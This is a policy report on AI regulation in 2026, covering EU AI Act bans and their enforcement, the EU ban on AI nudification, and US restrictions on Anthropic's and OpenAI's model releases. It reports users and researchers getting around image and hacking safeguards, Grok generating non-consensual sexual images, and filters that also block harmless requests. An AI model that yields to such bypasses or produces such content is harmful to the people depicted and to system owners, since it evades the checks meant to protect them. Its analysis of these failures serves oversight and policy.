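- scraping without any AI system;
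- collecting faces to train an image generator that produces fictitious people;
- keeping a database from before February 2025, provided nobody expands it by the banned method.

The ban on indiscriminately scraping facial images does not restrict facial recognition itself. A company can build the same product from lawfully obtained photographs, and other parts of the Act govern how customers use it to identify people. The scraping was not clearly legal before the Act. In the Commission's view, no ground in EU data-protection law could justify it for building such a database, so the Act mostly added a second prohibition and a larger fine.

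### Foreign providers and the maximum fine

Unlike the phthalate rules, the AI Act covered foreign suppliers from the start. Under Article 2, a provider anywhere in the world must comply with the Act if it supplies its system in the EU or if people use the system's output there. Supply includes online access and downloads, whether paid or free. An American company that offers emotion recognition to French employers through a website faces the same ban as a French company.

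The ban applies only to the EU market, so a European company loses its sales there but can still sell the same software to employers in countries that allow it. In that respect, the AI Act restricts exporters less than the chemical permit system does.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. If it put the chance of a fine that large at one in a hundred, the expected penalty would be only €7 million.

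The limits on fines differ for public bodies. Each member state decides whether and how far its own authorities can be fined, so the police may face no fines, even though the ban on live facial recognition mainly applies to them. EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million.

### Eighteen months without enforcement powers

The bans applied for a year and a half before the rules for enforcing them were fully in effect. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* dates the penalties from 2 August 2025, six months after the bans, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise treats Article 5 as enforceable from then. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took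 effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance, which contains the procedures for investigating a system. During that year, the law provided for fines, but authorities had little means of building a case.

Many member states had no authority in place either, although they had to name theirs by 2 August 2025. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. A state missing from the list may still have appointed an authority, but in May the Commission confirmed that states were still choosing theirs.

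According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), three sets of authorities have shared enforcement since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. For example, the AI Office handles a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model, while a national regulator normally handles a start-up's call-centre software built on someone else's model.

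Some countries divide enforcement further. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would make the central bank responsible for banned practices in finance, the employment regulator for emotion recognition at work, the media regulator for certain practices on online platforms, and the data-protection authority for other parts of the bans. Specialist regulators may spot violations that a general inspector would miss, but they may also interpret the same words differently, which would bring back some of the unevenness that a single EU law is meant to prevent.

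By early 2026, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission mentioned no case in its May review or when it announced the start of enforcement in August. Anyone affected can now complain to an authority, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" when it checks general-purpose models. If it treats banned practices the same way, companies may correct the first violations privately, and competitors would learn little about the chance of a fine.

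### Clearview AI and the limits of reach

Older data-protection cases show what can happen when a European regulator fines a company that has no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from billions of photographs scraped from social media and other websites. The Commission's guidelines give an example of banned scraping in which an unnamed company works in much the same way.

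Regulators pursued Clearview under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties come to €95.7 million. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria, objecting that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and orders.

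British courts have examined most closely how far data protection law reaches, under the UK's version of the GDPR. The British regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction over Clearview's handling of British residents' data, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

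The AI Act would probably be harder to apply to Clearview than the GDPR. Whether the GDPR applies depends on whose behaviour a company monitors, whereas under Article 2 of the AI Act it depends on where the provider supplies the system and where people use its output. If police in Ohio search for a Dutch tourist's face, Clearview has supplied nothing in the EU and nobody there uses the result. The ban would matter more if a European police force wanted to become a customer while Clearview kept expanding its database.

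This leakage differs from refrigerant smuggling because the customers were always outside Europe, and European law can't take them away. A large developer such as Google or OpenAI can less easily ignore a fine, because it has European offices, assets and paying customers to lose. Article 5 is therefore likely to bind companies that already compete for European business, but to do little about those that need nothing from Europe.

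### Whether EU rules change products elsewhere

The bans would achieve more if companies applied them worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the pattern of companies following strict EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) applies this reasoning to the AI Act, arguing that companies could technically maintain separate models for Europe and America, but that this would cost considerably more than maintaining one.

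Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds for AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) summarise both positions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. They rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to satisfy the GDPR, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra risk assessments and disclosures only to Europeans. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, if the EU specifies them early enough.

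Iradukunda (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign the code will in effect follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

The two arguments fit different kinds of rule, and neither is mainly about Article 5. The emotion recognition ban is easy to confine to Europe, since a provider can disable a feature for European employers or forbid the use in their contracts. The scraping ban can also be confined in practice, as Clearview's business shows. The manipulation ban is the most likely of the three to affect products elsewhere, although its wording is the hardest to apply. A developer that trains its chatbot not to exploit lonely or gullible users has little reason to train another version that does,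 though it could put some safeguards in a filter that runs only for European customers.

Political resistance may reduce that chance. Schwab and colleagues also report that Anton Leicht, a critic of relying on such rules, considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile. Leicht thinks EU technology rules once spread abroad because few people paid attention to them, and that this is no longer true of AI.

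### What companies gave up and what the bans missed

There is little sign that the eight bans kept any company from selling a profitable product. The Commission named none in its May 2026 review, although the review was not designed to measure lost revenue. The Commission's public consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 93 from associations. Most respondents did not ask the EU to remove any of the bans, and slightly more than 10 percent wanted to add more. If the bans had taken away valuable business, more companies might have objected. This indirect evidence is weak because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted silence on the list of bans as satisfaction with it.

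The wording of the bans suggests why the losses may have been small. Vendors of emotion recognition can still sell to call centres that want to monitor customers, companion apps can still compete for attention, and data-protection law already restricted indiscriminate face databases. Providers that sold mainly to employers or schools are the most likely to have suffered an absolute loss. The ban removes that market entirely, and European employers can't lawfully buy from a foreign rival instead.

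In the review, the Commission considered whether the list of bans needed changing. It would propose an addition only if a practice undermined fundamental rights or EU values and other EU laws did not already address it. Most member states saw no need for changes, largely because they had no experience of enforcing the existing bans. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk but marked the idea for further monitoring.

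It also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, most of them from the news media and many from outside Europe. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved closer study, and roughly two thirds of those, or some 750 incidents, involved practices that Article 5 banned or might need to ban. The reports were often too brief to classify with confidence, so these numbers are more useful for finding possible gaps in the Act than for estimating how often companies break the law.

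The main gap the Commission found concerned sexual images. Software that makes fake nude pictures of real people, including children, can do severe harm, but the bans on manipulation and exploitation do not cover it because it does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. Lawmakers had already begun to act on this, and an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that generate such material.

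## The EU ban on AI nudification

Nudification software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Small websites had offered it for years, but the scandal that led the EU to ban it involved a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025. Early in 2026 its users made a great many sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, as Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

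EU law at the time dealt mainly with what platforms did after someone posted such an image. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires every platform to remove illegal content once it knows about it. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of new features before launching them. Regulators began investigating X under this law and the GDPR almost immediately. But the Digital Services Act doesn't cover nudification apps that operate outside the platforms, and the AI Act required little more than a label on deepfakes.

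The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both proposed adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), one government called the issue important but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The ban has applied since 2 December, less than a year after the scandal.

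### Developers that already refused

One reason for the speed may be that the ban required little of most large developers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, write in *Addition to the AI Act* that most large general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, already had safeguards against such images. Köver adds that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, though users can get around the blocks. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Soares (2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, who expected the cost to these companies to be minimal because they already complied. Soares also notes that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June.

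None of these accounts gives figures for customers that strict developers lost to looser ones. There was certainly demand for what the strict developers refused to sell, since the most popular nudification sites receive tens of millions of visits a month. But people who visit those sites can keep using ChatGPT for everything else, so the strict developers probably lost some revenue without being put at much of a competitive disadvantage. Grok may be an exception, because it offered the images inside a general chatbot that competes directly with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

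The ban therefore did not save careful developers from losing to less careful competitors. Its official justification is the harm to victims, as in the version of the worked example where only outsiders suffer.

### When a provider breaks the law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Under both bans, a provider that supplies a system in the EU breaks the law in two situations.

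In the simpler situation, the banned output is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, the authorities have to establish three things:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the banned output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible";
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

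Because the output must be reproducible, a single unusual result is not enough to establish a breach. The last condition has two parts, so a provider with a good filter could still be in breach if it ignored reports that people were bypassing it.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text, gives examples of safeguards. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, restrict what users may do, detect abuse and act on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The binding text is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, so a company under investigation will rely on the recital.

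Recital 12 also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate or manipulate images. A developer may train a model that can generate convincing nude bodies and sell it for art or medicine, if its safeguards keep customers from making nude images of real people. The law is therefore weaker than a full ban on the capability but stricter than a ban on its use, because a provider can break it before any customer misuses the system.

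Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data-protection authority, told Soares that the measure was "not a strict prohibition" and concerned how people use the systems, not the technology. Her description understates the duty on providers, who must change what ordinary users can generate with their products. Seck and Maier point out that the drafts from Parliament and the Council both already exempted systems with effective safeguards, although the law firm A&O Shearman had described them as bans on systems "capable of" generating such images. Lawmakers had little choice but to include the exemption, since no known safeguard stops every attempt and a ban on the capability itself would have removed most image generators from the market.

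### Consent, realism and nudity

The ban on intimate material requires that the person shown be identifiable, for example by face, name or online account, so it doesn't cover a nude of someone who doesn't exist. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for a holiday photograph doesn't count as consent to having it turned into a nude.

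The body, face or voice must be realistic, but the scene need not be. The ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the Moon, but not a cartoon of the same politician. The picture must show intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or depict sexually explicit activity. Changing the background or brightness of an existing nude doesn't count as manipulation, but removing the remaining clothes does.

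These limits exclude many of the pictures that caused the scandal. Seck and Maier note that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, which the ban would not necessarily cover, although the harm can be severe. The same is probably true of the AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie that circulated before Parliament voted. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, also mentioned to Soares images that show Muslim women without their hijabs, which some victims experience as a serious violation. A developer could lawfully compete for customers who want such pictures, as long as its system does not generate nudity.

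A narrower definition makes the rule easier to apply. A classifier can recognise exposed genitals far more reliably than humiliation, and an inspector can check the result against a short list. The narrower definition also protects virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations, which recital 12 lists as lawful. Doctors may use a system that depicts an unconscious patient's body when treatment requires it.

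### Which users the ban covers

A deployer, meaning an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making banned material. This applies whether the deployer chose a system without safeguards or bypassed the safeguards of one that had them. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary posters does not break the law, even if it produces a nude by accident.

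The rule also has a large gap. Under Article 2(10) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the duties on deployers don't apply to individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore likely to fall outside the Act. Such cases are left to criminal law, so the outcome will depend on the country until that law is consistent across the EU. An EU directive due to apply from 2027 will require every member state to criminalise making such images and then making them public, but it doesn't cover someone who makes one and keeps it private.

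This leaves providers as the main target, which suits a ban meant to hold them all to the same minimum standard. It also means the EU has done little to reduce demand.

### An app, a chatbot and a downloadable model

The law is easiest to apply to a website that offers to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Under recital 12, a system made for intimate images should have a reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A box that users tick to confirm consent records only the uploader's claim. Even if the operator successfully argued that the site was intended only for consensual images, it would still need adequate safeguards, because any visitor can repeat the result with another photograph.

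Whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot complies with the ban depends on how easily users can obtain the images. The provider has probably complied if one user extracts a nude after days of attempts and nobody can do it again. If a prompt that works every time circulates in a forum, the outcome is reproducible and needs no technical skill. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards matched the best available and that it fixed the weakness once somebody reported it. Grok as it worked in early 2026 would probably have failed this test for images that exposed intimate parts, but not for the bikini pictures.

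Article 5 also applies to open-weight models, which are the hardest case because the developer loses control of each copy once somebody downloads it. If a freshly downloaded image model undresses the person in a photograph on request, the output is foreseeable and reproducible without modification. A filter on the developer's website doesn't affect copies that people run at home, so the developer needs safeguards built into the model, such as cleaner training data or trained refusal.

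Retraining a model to comply with requests it had refused is a significant technical modification. Köver explains that the law treats the altered system as a new one, for which the person who altered it is responsible. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for this division of responsibility. AlgorithmWatch believes that holding the original developer liable for every conceivable abuse would hamper open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

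A model that comes with a separate filter, which a user can disable by editing a line of code, falls between these cases. The regulation does not define "significant", and a regulator could reasonably decide that such an edit is trivial and the safeguard therefore inadequate. Developers also cannot recall released copies once a weakness is known. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the system was released. This may mean only publishing a safer version, which abusers have no reason to install.

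### Ten websites on the first day

On the morning the ban took effect, Alexios Mantzarlis of the news site Indicator and Benjamin Shultz of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked whether the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of them were, in both Germany and Italy. Together the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb.

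The researchers uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a woman to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without asking for payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. Shultz said the ban was "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED magazine report.

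The researchers acknowledge that because the woman in the test image doesn't exist, undressing her was legal, and a site could claim that it would have refused a photograph of a real person. That seems unlikely, since a site that relies on a checkbox has no obvious way to tell the two apart, but the audit doesn't rule it out. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test them with real images donated by volunteers.

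The check on the first morning shows that the threat of a fine had not persuaded these operators to leave in advance, although they had known the date since July. It can't show how well the authorities will enforce the ban. The traffic figures count visits, not people or pictures, and they are from October, before the ban, so they can't show whether it reduced demand or moved customers to smaller sites. Measuring either would require repeating the audit with a wider sample after regulators have acted. The tenth site's absence is evidence of success only if its operator withdrew because of the law.

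The sites were reachable even in Italy and Germany, two of the better-prepared countries. Berdaï told Soares in June that authorities could not enforce the AI Act until their parliaments had passed national laws. Italy was among the few countries with such a law at the time, and Germany gave the job of enforcement to its Federal Network Agency in the summer, with more than 40 new posts. Many other member states were unprepared, and Austria still had no responsible authority on 2 December, according to its Green party, Grüne (2026).

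### The fine for a small company

Article 99(6) of the AI Act caps the fine for breaking Article 5 at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and whichever is higher for others. A nudification firm with a turnover of €1 million can therefore be fined at most €70,000. If its owner puts the chance of punishment at one in ten, the expected penalty is at most €7,000.

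The firm may earn far more than that by staying. The EU accounted for about a sixth of visits to the ten sites in October. If the same share of the firm's revenue comes from the EU, leaving would cost it about €167,000 in revenue a year. Even if half of that went on expenses, the firm would give up more than €80,000 in annual profit to avoid a fine of at most €70,000. An authority could fine the firm again if it carried on, but a single fine might not deter it even if punishment were certain.

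Lawmakers wrote the lower ceiling to keep an honest mistake from ruining a start-up. The AI Act also tells member states to consider small companies' economic viability when they impose penalties. That makes little sense for a company whose whole business is illegal. The new regulation gives a similar lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but not for breaches of Article 5. A small company with a turnover of €40 million can therefore be fined up to €2.8 million, while a mid-cap with €100 million can be fined up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover.

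X faces stronger pressure because the EU's AI Office, which supervises Grok as part of a very large platform, can order changes as well as impose fines. If a company ignores an order, the Office can also charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The ban is therefore the greatest threat to companies with the most to lose in the EU market, and the majority of them had already complied. National authorities are usually responsible for small sites that run on another developer's model, and their fines may be too low to deter these sites and hard to collect abroad.

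### App stores, payment firms and hosts

When regulators can't enforce a fine against a site's operator, they can try to act against the companies it depends on. If an app store removes the product or a card company stops processing payments, the operator gains less by breaking the rule, so even a small expected penalty may deter it. These intermediaries also have offices, assets and other business in Europe, which Clearview AI lacked.

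The sites in the audit relied on services from Google and from Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online and load quickly. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mantzarlis also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one site. The audit doesn't establish whether anyone had modified Qwen, so it doesn't show whether Alibaba's safeguards were inadequate. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but software that undresses people in photographs doesn't need the newest model. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, the sites could keep using their copies.

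On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission announced requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta in its press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission sent the requests to these intermediaries under the Digital Services Act because the new ban binds only providers and deployers of AI systems. The requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

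Payment firms and the registrars that sell and manage web addresses received no such request. The Austrian Greens criticised Visa and Mastercard as well as Google. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose requiring payment providers, app stores, hosts and registrars to check whom they serve. They suggest a form of liability from British law that makes companies responsible for failing to prevent certain offences. The strongest duties in the Digital Services Act currently apply only to very large platforms and search engines, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU.

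Their evidence comes from a search for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. That figure includes people whose names appeared only in old search records. Manipulated images of eight women were still online. More directly relevant to nudification, 22 members had their portrait or biography on a page that linked to an AI tool. Such "gateway" pages direct customers to these tools without making any images, and Shultz and colleagues want the ban extended to them.

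The study also found that in late September, Google's results for ten of the politicians still included records from CFAKE, a site whose domain authorities had seized in June. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain as soon as authorities seize it. This would make old pages harder to find, but an operator could still reopen the service at a new address, and regulators would have to find it again each time.

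### Britain, the United States and Australia

Other countries have divided responsibility differently between those who make the tool, those who use it and those who host the results.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Whom they target |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban on supplying systems made for such images or lacking adequate safeguards | Providers, and deployers outside private life |
| United Kingdom | Offences of making or supplying the tools and of creating the images; removal within 48 hours | Toolmakers, users and platforms |
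| United States | Removal within 48 hours; seizure of domains by New York prosecutors | Platforms and site operators |
| Australia | Federal offence of transmitting the images, with up to six years in prison | People who share the images |

The United Kingdom comes closest to prohibiting the capability. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on new offences under the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offences cover making a nudification tool as well as supplying one, whereas the EU does not prohibit development. These are crimes, so prosecutors can pursue the people behind a tool even if their company has a small turnover. Police still have to identify them, and a British prosecution poses little threat to an anonymous operator who never travels to Britain.

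American authorities have shown they can act without waiting for a foreign company to pay. When New York prosecutors seize a domain, the address stops working for visitors everywhere, including in Europe. Seizure doesn't require a finding about the site's safeguards, but it affects only one address at a time. The 48-hour rule applies only after someone has made and posted an image.

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a comparison written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes Australian offences that punish individuals. The maximum sentence rises to seven years if the person who shared an image also made or altered it, and the state of Victoria separately punishes production. South Korea also punishes people who buy, keep or watch such images, with up to three years in prison. These laws address demand, which the EU ban barely affects, and they still apply when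 someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They affect competition between providers only if enough customers fear being caught.

### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

In March, Seck and Maier objected that the drafts gave too little detail on which safeguards would be sufficient. Each company could interpret "effective" in its own favour. A chatbot provider that chose the most lenient reading could refuse fewer requests than its rival and still argue that it complies. A common floor should prevent this undercutting. The phthalate restriction, by comparison, gives manufacturers and inspectors the same limit of 0.1 percent. Seck and Maier wanted providers to explain in detail how their safeguards work, so that independent experts could test the claims.

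Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann defend a standard of adequacy, though they also want strict safeguards and regular testing. Users keep finding new ways around filters, so every provider would break a rule that required perfection. A fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, and abusers could use it to learn exactly what they had to defeat. Recital 12 refers to the state of the art, which lets the standard rise as safeguards improve. A provider can't justify keeping an old filter if its competitors have adopted a much better one at reasonable cost.

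This answer is a convincing defence of a flexible standard, but not of the lack of guidance on how to meet it. The Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to adapt their products without them. The guidelines could say how many attempts a tester should make, which known tricks a system must resist and how quickly a provider must respond to a report. Any such test would be a proxy, and developers might prepare for it while leaving other weaknesses unfixed, but rivals would at least face the same test.

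Testing also faces legal obstacles. An outside expert testing whether a chatbot undresses real people needs photographs of people who have agreed to the test. For child sexual abuse material, recital 13 allows safety testing only where national law provides a defence, so the same test may be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

A site that must prove that the person depicted consented may have to collect identity documents, which Seck and Maier warn could endanger sex workers and others who have reason to stay anonymous. A cautious provider will prefer to refuse all nudity, including the consensual images that the law permits. The vague standard therefore causes an absolute loss beyond what lawmakers intended, and the loss falls on the providers that try hardest to comply. The vagueness makes little difference to the sites in the audit, because a checkbox is inadequate on any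 plausible reading of the standard.

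## US limits on single developers and rival models from abroad

The EU's prohibitions apply to every provider that serves Europeans, but in June 2026 the US government restricted AI developers one at a time. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own. The limits lasted only weeks, but they are a rare example of binding restraint that did not apply to every developer. They also started an argument about whether one country can keep a capability off the market when foreign developers are only months behind.

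### From a voluntary framework to an export order

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directs agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

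A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests and many harmless ones that looked similar. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

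The department's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, customers could already get the behaviour that alarmed the government by paying for a direct competitor's model or downloading a Chinese one for free.

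The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also rejects more harmless programming requests than before, and Anthropic's rivals did not have to add a similar one, so part of Anthropic's competitive disadvantage remained after the suspension ended.

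### A rule aimed at products

The US Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models, and to access to them, through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this extension unprecedented and describes the measures as "targeted, company-specific actions".

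*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds the legal basis for the order uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country. US law can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code, and regulators had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

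The order clearly stated which products it covered but did not say publicly what a model must not be able to do, so other developers could not tell whether their next release would provoke the same response. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It asked for a transparent process set by statute, and later for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It did not object to government power over releases as such.

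### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 government-approved companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned a general release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that the government had requested the limit and that agreeing was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer networks.

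OpenAI could in principle have refused the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier worked as an implicit threat. In the terms of the worked example, that treatment raised the expected penalty for releasing a model against the government's wishes, although no law defined the offence. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system, despite the wording of the executive order. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but warns that a president with this much discretion could hold back one company's product while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

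The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy". Secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a common floor, because a developer that can't see the rule that is supposed to bind its rivals will not trust that they are holding back.

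### Did customers leave?

For almost three weeks, customers who wanted Fable had to use a weaker Claude model or go to another company. This was an unusually clear case of the competitive penalty, because a government restricted one developer and left the others free to sell. The size of the penalty is unknown, since nobody has published a count of the customers who switched because of the suspension.

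The available reports concern a broader trend. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), which summarises CNBC reporting, names three companies that use Chinese models. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify have used several open-weight models. Their main reason was cost, and the article does not connect their decisions to the Fable order. Four days into the suspension, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected foreign customers to drift towards models from their own countries.

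Even good figures for June would be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent ban. Many businesses need more than three weeks to change suppliers, and Linthicum expected the dispute to end within days. OpenAI's newest models, the most obvious alternative, were also unavailable to most customers for part of that period.

### How far behind are the open models?

A national ban has little effect on a capability that people can download from abroad. Researchers can estimate how soon a capability will be available to download by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through their developer's service.

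*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights became public on 4 November.

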